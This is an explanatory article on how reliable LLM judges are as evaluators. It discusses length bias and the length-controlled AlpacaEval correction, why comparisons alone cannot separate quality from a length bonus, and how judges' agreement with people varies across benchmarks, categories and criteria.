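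Whether a preference for longer answers is an error depends on the pairs being judged. LLMBar is a benchmark of 419 pairs in which people have marked the answer that follows the instruction better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge all of them. On the natural pairs, the better answer was the longer one 56% of the time, and the judge chose the longer one 55% of the time. On a set called Neighbor, which pairs good answers with worse ones that look attractive, the better answer was the longer one only 13% of the time, but the judge chose the longer one 40% of the time. The difference between these rates gives the judge a group-wise bias toward length of 27 points on Neighbor, while it had no such bias on the natural pairs.

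### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The first widely used correction for length came in 2024, for the AlpacaEval leaderboard. On each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The leaderboard's makers randomised the order of the answers but did not originally correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the makers analysed.

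Developers could exploit this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers and compared them with its own normal ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%. (Yann Dubois, who led this work, did not write the paper on Bayesian regressions from the UK AI Security Institute.)

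Their correction is a logistic regression. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The last term, which includes the difficulty $\gamma_x$, allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline.

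After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

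Some sensitivity to length remained after the correction. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed. The regression may have missed part of the bias, or the concise answers may have left out things that users need. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume evaluators want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. If a model writes more because it has more to say, the correction removes part of a lead it deserves. The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that the judge favored length more than the site's visitors did, though they may favor it too.

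The correction also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate for this mix was 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects brought this down to 12.2%.

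### Why comparisons alone cannot settle it

The AlpacaEval regression can estimate a length effect because it gives each model a single level of quality. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. This is fair only if the model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, after allowing for the instruction's difficulty.

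Xu and colleagues examined what happens without that restriction, when every answer has its own quality. In their model, the log-odds that the judge picks answer A over answer B are

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ its length, $c$ the judge's bonus per unit of length, and $\kappa$ a preference for the answer shown first. If every answer's quality rises by $d$ times its length and $c$ falls by $d$, the quality difference grows by $d(x_A - x_B)$ and the difference in length bonus shrinks by the same amount, so the prediction doesn't change.

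Take a long answer with $x = 1$ and a short one with $x = 0$, and ignore position. These three accounts all fit a judge that picks the long answer 62% of the time:

| | Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Bonus for length | Log-odds for long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge, worse answer wins | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Biased judge, equal answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
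| Fair judge, better answer wins | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Comparing more answers doesn't help separate quality from a length bonus. If the long answer is compared with another long one, both have gained the same amount of quality and the bonuses cancel. If it is compared with another short one, the sums work out as in the table. An evaluator can infer only each answer's total of quality and bonus from the verdicts. Position bias can be separated from quality because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders.

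Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open models. They fixed the bonus at various values, let the qualities adjust, and checked how well the model fitted. Within each set, the fit was identical to four decimal places at every value, even as the number of comparisons grew from 240 to 6,320. The algebra guarantees this result, so the test illustrates the proof but adds no separate evidence for it. In practice, this means that collecting more verdicts won't solve the problem.

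The researchers say that the proof would not surprise a psychometrician, since exam designers have long faced similar problems. They object that evaluators report "debiased" scores as if they had measured the bias, when the result comes from an assumption.

### Where correction helped and where it hurt

The usual assumption is that an answer's quality is unrelated to its length. A correction based on this assumption treats any tendency of longer answers to win as bias and removes most of that tendency.

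Xu and colleagues built a test in which the assumption holds. Each answer consisted of six true or false statements about the Moon, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half the answers also had an empty but authoritative-sounding clause after each statement. The task was to use the judge's comparisons to identify the five entirely correct answers in each set of 30.

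| Judge | Best answers found, uncorrected | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |

Only the change for Llama is statistically significant, because the other models judged only three to five sets each. The correction could not improve GPT-5.1's ranking. Haiku slightly preferred the plain answers, and correcting for that made its ranking a little worse.

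Correction also raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with people on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, from 58% to 86% on Neighbor and from 63% to 80% on another set, while agreement on the natural pairs barely changed, from 94% to 93%. But here the researchers fitted the correction for length and formatting to the human labels, so these results don't show that a correction works without human labels.

On SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to get higher scores. Correcting for length therefore penalized good summaries, and the ranking found 43% of the best ones instead of 52%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the correction reduced the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%. Nectar is weaker evidence of harm because its reference rankings come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, moving away from its rankings could be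 an improvement.

In simulations, correcting for length helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many answers it compared. An evaluator can't use these numbers as a rule, because measuring the true correlation requires knowing the quality of the answers.

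### Trusted labels, or the same content at two lengths

As a first remedy, Xu and colleagues propose collecting a few trusted labels and correcting for length only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the original ranking does. They tested this rule with 6,000 simulated decisions for each number of labels. With five labels, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice. With ten or more it never did, although the data are compatible with an error in up to 6% of answer sets.

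The rule is cautious: when a correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with 10 labels and 59% with 40. The rule also only determines whether to apply a given correction, and measuring how large the bias is takes many more labels.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a strong model could provide the labels, at about $0.14 for 40. But this tests the correction against that model's preferences. If the stronger model also prefers elaborate answers, its labels will make the weaker judge's bias look legitimate.

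The second remedy is to write the same content at two lengths. The two versions are then equal in quality, so quality cancels out when the judge compares them, and any preference that remains after showing both orders must be the bonus for length, $c$. If the judge picks the long version in 73% of such comparisons, $c$ is about 1. The researchers applied this to their 48 sets by treating the plain and elaborated versions of each answer as equal in quality. Moving the bonus up to one unit from its best estimate lowered the log-likelihood by up to 10.8 with 8 pairs of versions and by up to 172.7 with 40 pairs. A drop of about 2 is normally enough to reject a value.

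This method measures causal bias only if the two versions are equally good. That assumption is easy to defend when the longer version adds a clause without any content, but harder when it adds an example or definition, which may help a beginner and annoy an expert. If the longer version is more useful, the method counts a preference for it as bias. Asking people to compare the same two versions would show whether they also prefer the longer one.

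A judge's preference also depends on the kind of extra text. In a separate test with content held equal, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate version every time, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. An evaluator who tested it only with filler would conclude that it penalizes longer answers.

### The near-zero correlations in 21 judges

Recent studies disagree widely about how much judges favour longer answers. At one extreme, Norman and colleagues found almost no effect in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length (A minus B) and the judge's verdict was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 0.0103, and was below 0.005 for 18 of the 21. They recommend that evaluators using standard pairwise instructions stop making length bias a prominent part of their checks, but caution that other instructions or tasks could give different results.

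A raw correlation can't support that recommendation without the same figure for people. If people's verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 with length, a judge with a correlation of zero undervalues longer answers. Norman and colleagues cite the AlpacaEval work as the source of their measure, but that work controls for the model and the instruction when estimating the effect of length, and a raw correlation doesn't.

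The values are also suspiciously small. These judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs without ties. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to length, its choices should have about 70% of the correlation with length that people's choices have. So either people's choices on MT-Bench are almost unrelated to length, or all 21 judges lean against longer answers by just enough to cancel the relationship. On LLMBar's natural pairs, people preferred the longer answer 56% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 if length is recorded only as longer or shorter. Even if the true correlation were zero, chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs.

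The published correlations may be tiny because of how the verdicts were coded. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the paper doesn't specify how it combined the two runs or treated ties. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. Its verdict is "A" when that answer comes first and "B" when it comes second. If the analysis reverses the length difference along with the order, the correlation is strongly positive. If it keeps the original length difference for both runs, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero. Only pairs on which a judge picked a different answer when the order changed would then affect the result, which would give tiny values like the published ones.

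This is a guess. The individual verdicts would settle it, and Norman and colleagues plan to release them. Until then, the near-zero correlations are not good evidence that length bias has disappeared.

### A coding error that reversed the results

The same kind of mistake occurred in *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 comparison of ways to reduce bias. It used 50 pairs of a short answer and an expanded version meant to add words but no facts. The first version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answers, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was the shorter one. When the author recoded the verdicts by actual length, three judges appeared to prefer longer answers, one preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

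The two sets of scores can be combined to work out what happened in each group of pairs, assuming that the underlying verdicts did not change. A score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, except in the first column, which treats the "expanded" position as longer in all 50 pairs:

| Judge | First version | Corrected, all 50 pairs | Implied, 34 pairs with a longer expansion | Implied, 16 other pairs |
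|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |

The published abstract of *Judging the Judges* describes Llama and the two Gemini models as showing classical verbosity bias. The breakdown makes this doubtful, because most of their preference for longer answers comes from the 16 pairs in which the expansion had failed. Three judges, including Claude, chose the longer text in all 16, although Claude strongly favoured the shorter text in the other pairs. The shorter texts in those 16 pairs may have been worse. On the 34 pairs that worked as intended, no judge clearly favoured the padded answer. Llama's score of +0.18 means 20 verdicts for the padded answer and 14 for the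 shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance.

A second test checked whether the judges could recognise useful length. They compared each of 25 thorough answers with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A careful person would probably both dislike padding and prefer complete answers.

The judge's prompt also affected the scores. When it required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score on the 50 pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. Evaluators should therefore test a judge with the prompt they will use.

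### Lengthening the worse answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a harsher test. They took pairs with human verdicts and had a language model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, while keeping the content of both as unchanged as possible. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, contains 291 such pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the original pairs and the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong after the change:

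| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.5% | 73.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini agreed with people equally often on the original pairs, but o4-mini lost almost three times as many correct verdicts.

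The figures for weak judges partly reflect noise. An unbiased judge that chose at random would lose about half of its correct verdicts, and JudgeLM was barely better than random to begin with. Auto-J's loss of 73.8% is too high for noise alone to explain.

The test also depends on the better answer still being better after the edit. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the 500 edited pairs and dropped the 209 on which it disagreed with the original human verdict. Two PhD students then reviewed 16 of the length pairs and found the better answer unchanged in all of them. With so few pairs, the true failure rate could still be about 17%. The students were also told to ignore length, so their answers don't show which version people would choose in ordinary use. The filter may also have removed the pairs most likely to mislead a judge, since it dropped any pair that fooled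 Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist length bias and 11 other biases. For a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct verdicts lost across all the biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. But its accuracy was higher on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%). The edits were meant to make the worse answer more tempting, so the judge may have learned to mark down features such as length and confident wording, which would bias it against ordinary answers that have them.

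### How much of the conflict comes from the measures

Much of the disagreement between these studies remains when the judge is the same. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.0103 on MT-Bench, but chose the more elaborate of two equivalent answers every time in the test by Xu and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.0011, but a score of +0.44 on the expanded answers. The correlation mixes length with quality, and results from the two answer orders may cancel out. The other tests hold content roughly fixed and add a particular kind of text, so results from one measure can't confirm or refute results from another.

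Judges also differ when the measure is the same. In the Moon test, quality and elaboration were unrelated by design. The estimated bonus for elaboration was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, which would give the elaborate one of two equally good answers an 86% chance of winning. The bonus was 0.98 (73%) for GPT-4o mini, 0.14 (53%) for GPT-5.1 and −0.50 (38%) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger judges were generally closer to neutral, but some of them judged only one or two sets of answers, and all the answers were lists of simple facts.

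To find out whether a judge overvalues length in a real evaluation, an evaluator needs to know how often people choose the longer answer on the same pairs. *Judging the Judges* compared judges with people in this way for formatting. On 30 pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings and lists, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough, but most of these judges still favored formatting more than the people did. The same comparison for length would also need to separate pairs by how much longer one answer is, because a judge might match people on small differences and still overvalue an answer three times as long.

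## Whether agreement holds across categories of question

A judge's overall agreement with people is an average over the questions in the validation set. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of mathematics pairs, 88% of coding pairs and 70% of writing pairs. Its overall agreement is about 84% on an equal mixture of the three, but only about 74% for a company whose questions are 80% writing, 10% mathematics and 10% coding. MT-Bench similarly mixes eight categories, and Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4's trouble with mathematics only because they tested mathematics separately.

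### JudgeBench: pairs with one wrong answer

People's votes can be a poor standard on hard questions, because a hurried labeller may prefer the answer that looks more plausible. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses questions with known answers, drawn from college-level exams for knowledge, logic puzzles for reasoning, and competition problems for mathematics and coding.

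GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers kept only the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, then paired one of each. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and their average lengths are almost identical (562 and 561 tokens). A judge therefore can't do well by preferring one model's style or the longer answer.

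Each judge saw all 350 pairs in both orders. It got credit if it picked the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer the question first | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
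| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to answer first | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini (high), told to answer first | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each order of the answers would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because they had selected questions that were difficult for it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers instead, its own score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

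Accuracy varies widely between categories, which the totals don't show. OpenAI's o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly but misjudged almost a third of the knowledge pairs. A model can also be good at solving problems but worse at judging answers to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. All four models tested on both tasks were better at solving than judging in coding, but the reverse was true in mathematics. A judgment counted as correct only if the model was right with the answers in both orders, which may explain part of the coding gap.

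### Scores above 95%

The best judges have since come close to a perfect score. In the 2026 re-run by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. This scoring is more lenient than the original because it uses one verdict per pair and seems to leave out ties. GPT-4o gets 66.7% under these rules, ten points more than its best score in the original tests. But Opus changed its verdict on only 2.2% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so it would probably still score above 90% under the original rules.

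Weaker judges still lag, by amounts that vary by category. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with a judge called JEV on the same 350 pairs. A team member who could not see the labels or verdicts decided which answers were correct. Of the 69 disputed pairs, this person sided with GPT-6 on 57 and JEV on one, and the rest were undecided. In the reasoning disputes, the decisions favored GPT-6 on 27 pairs and JEV on none. The gap between the two judges was widest in reasoning and coding and narrowest in knowledge.

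The rise in scores shows that the best judges can usually tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on exam and competition questions. Norman and colleagues report only a total, however, so we can't tell whether the judges do equally well in each category. At 95.6%, Opus made about 15 mistakes. If all of them were on coding pairs, its accuracy there would be only 64%, which is unlikely but consistent with the total.

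The scores also don't show how well judges handle questions without a checkable answer. JudgeBench contains no creative writing, although Norman and colleagues say it does. Tan and colleagues say a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and last whether people would like its style. A wedding speech has no correct version, so a judge comparing two speeches that both follow the instructions has to rely mostly on style, which JudgeBench was built to exclude.

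Newer judges have barely improved on MT-Bench, where many questions are open-ended. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 may still be better at judging writing, because people's votes on MT-Bench conflict so often that even an ideal judge would disagree with many of them. Finding out whether judges have improved at judging writing requires a different test.

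High scores on JudgeBench may not carry over to longer factual work either. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect errors in the work of AI research agents. The best judges detected 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in the final reports. Several leading models were better at detecting structural errors in tool use than claims that the evidence didn't support.

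### JUDGE-BENCH and its 20 datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), which combines 20 datasets with human labels for properties such as grammar, toxicity and factual consistency. Most tasks involve rating or classifying single texts instead of comparing two.

GPT-4o's average kappa on the classification tasks was 0.28, but this average describes few of them well. Its kappa was 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs and −0.24 on DICES-990, a set of safety labels for chatbot conversations. For some datasets, the researchers also measured how well one person's labels matched the combined labels of the group:

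| Dataset | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Persona Chat (dialogue) | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Topical Chat (dialogue) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (safety) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The human figures are somewhat too high, because each person is compared with group labels that include their own. On the two dialogue sets, people still agreed with each other far better than GPT-4o agreed with them, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain its low scores. On DICES-990, people agreed little among themselves, but a judge that chose at random would score a kappa of about zero, and all six models in the main results had negative kappas. Either the models understood the question differently from people, or someone coded the labels the wrong way round.

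On graded tasks, every model's scores also correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do. But the two groups seem to have rated mostly different datasets, so the tasks could explain the difference.

### A pooled reliability of 0.944

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items, not between raters. A value of 1 means that all raters give identical scores. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 5:

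| Benchmark | Reliability of the six models' average | Agreement between models' and people's averages | Average gap between the two, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.969 | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.963 | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.957 | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.820 | 0.565 | 15.7% |
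| MT-Bench | 0.632 | 0.517 | 8.5% |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.573 | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| All 150 items | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |

The bottom row pools all the items, which makes the models look more consistent than they were on some kinds of item. Almost all raters give a toxic post and a good summary very different scores, and this extra variation between items makes their disagreements look small in comparison.

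The last column shows that the models' scores were closest to people's on MT-Bench, even though the intraclass correlation was lowest there. The scores on MT-Bench probably varied little between items, so even small disagreements accounted for much of the variation. Small errors can still reverse a pairwise verdict when the two answers are close.

The researchers also contrast the models' reliability of 0.632 on MT-Bench with 0.899 for the students. That comparison favours the students, because an average over 12 students is steadier than one over six models. With six students, the figure would be about 0.82, still clearly higher than the models'.

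The difference between female and male students was smaller. On the 0 to 10 scale, the models' agreement was 0.805 with the six women and 0.751 with the six men. On the 0 to 5 scale, it was nearly equal (0.831 and 0.839). The men also agreed less with each other on the 0 to 10 scale, so noise in their scores may explain the gap. Six students per group are too few to show that models agree better with women in general.

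### One judge, three criteria

A judge's agreement with people can also vary by criterion on the same pairs. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, who are not the group behind JudgeBench, asked models to answer questions about social values as typical members of various groups in Singapore. A Mistral model compared these answers with GPT-4.1's. Three people then judged 100 of the comparisons. The researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner:

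| Criterion | Judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the group's actual values | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| Sounds like a member of the group | 0.318 | 0.388 |
| Better overall | 0.568 | 0.552 |

The judge matched the human level overall, which would normally count as a successful validation, but its agreement was only 0.318 on which answer sounded more authentic. The researchers conclude that people should check its verdicts on this criterion.

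Between the first row and the second, kappa fell by 0.31 for the judge but also by 0.22 for people, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the criterion. The remaining gap of 0.07 could be chance with only 100 comparisons, although the raw agreement rates, 47.0% for the judge and 57.7% for people, also suggest that the judge is somewhat worse.

### When both verdicts are defensible

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work without saying who the explanation is for. One answer is four plain sentences, which would be better for a child, and the other is a page about antibodies and memory cells, which would be better for a biology student. A careful person could defend either choice. Suppose also that, over many pairs like this, people pick the short answer 80% of the time and the judge picks it 20% of the time. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 32% of pairs, even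 though none of the verdicts is wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that a single rater could consider more than one verdict reasonable. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater may be sure of a different verdict. Most validation sets don't distinguish the two, because they make raters choose one option.

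The lost information can't be recovered from the votes. Suppose 55% of people call a comment toxic and 45% call it not toxic. They might all be certain, or 40% might accept only "toxic", 30% only "not toxic", and the other 30% either answer, splitting evenly when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same votes, but the share of people who would accept "toxic" is 55% in the first and 70% in the second. Moderators who want to remove anything a reader could reasonably call toxic need to know which case applies. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people rate, these views can be recovered from votes only if the available options cover every combination of verdicts a rater might find reasonable.

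They then tested how much this affects the choice of judge, using eight models and 11 rating tasks, such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The usual method picks the judge whose forced choices best match people's. For toxicity, this method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable verdicts, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

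This 30% is the largest loss the researchers report, and it depends on their assumptions about which other verdicts people would have accepted, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They varied the share of people who chose the negative label but would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured for the models. The results show that the usual method can pick a much worse judge, but not how often it does so with real people. The tasks didn't include choosing the better of two chatbot answers, although the method can handle such comparisons.

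The simplest remedy is to add an option for unclear cases and tell people exactly when to use it. MT-Bench already allows ties, but a tie suggests that two answers are equally good, not that the better one depends on the reader. Another is to ask people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In the simulations, having both kinds of label for 100 items was almost as useful as having them for all items.

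People may also agree about the attributes of two answers and still disagree about which answer is better. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people gave the same verdict on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of specific attributes (92%), but on only 246 of 396 comparisons of overall quality (62%). Most of the cases were known disagreements, so 62% is not a typical rate, but the contrast suggests that these people differed mainly in how much weight they gave to each attribute. A judge that weights the attributes differently from a particular person isn't necessarily wrong.

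Indeterminacy can't explain every low score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967. When people agree this closely, a judge that often disagrees with them is probably making mistakes.

### Comparing the judge with people in each category

To separate a hard category from a bad judge, an evaluator can compare the judge's agreement rate with the human one in each category. Here is the judge from the opening example again, with invented human figures:

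| Category | Judge and a person | Two people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% | 97% | −2 points |
| Coding | 88% | 96% | −8 points |
| Writing | 70% | 69% | +1 point |

Agreement is lowest for writing, but the judge agrees with a person there as often as a second person would. Replacing people with the judge would reduce agreement most in coding. For mathematics and coding, the evaluator should also check verdicts against known solutions or tests where possible, because people can make the same mistakes as the judge. Each category needs its own labels, often 250 or more.

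*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between the judge and people on whether a submission was valid, while pairs of people ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On a five-level score for structure, the judge's kappa was 0.84, within the human range of 0.74 to 0.90. This kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The judge gave exactly the same structure score as people only 66.7% of the time, so raw agreement would have made structure look like its weakest area.

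Kappa still depends on how common each verdict is in a category. At 90% agreement, kappa is 0.80 if the two verdicts are equally common, but about −0.05 if the same verdict makes up 95% of each rater's choices. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern between LLM judges, with high raw agreement but kappa-like scores near or below zero. Evaluators should therefore report how common each verdict is in every category.

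### Low accuracy without a favourite

A judge can be right less often about coding than about writing without being biased toward any source or type of answer. The larger Prometheus 2 model was right on only 40.3% of JudgeBench pairs, and its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 40.0%. But it chose the first answer 331 times and the second 328 times, so it had no overall preference for either position.

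*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports errors by judges that classify single items instead of comparing pairs. At default settings, GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 99.2% on items where people nearly agreed to 60.3% on ambiguous items, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 94.4% to 70.2%. On the ambiguous items, GLM had a clear bias toward leniency, with 50 of its 56 errors too lenient, while Haiku's errors were split almost evenly, with 23 of 42 too lenient.

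Even errors that favour neither model can distort a ranking if they are more common in some categories than in others. Suppose people prefer model P to model Q in 70% of coding pairs and 30% of writing pairs, with equal numbers of each, so the two models are tied overall. A judge makes random errors on 25% of coding pairs and 5% of writing pairs, regardless of which model people prefer. It gives P a win rate of 60% in coding and 32% in writing, or 46% overall. P loses four points because it is stronger in the category where the judge is less accurate. Separate win rates for each category would show where the difference comes from, and a more accurate judge for coding, or tests that run the code, would reduce it.
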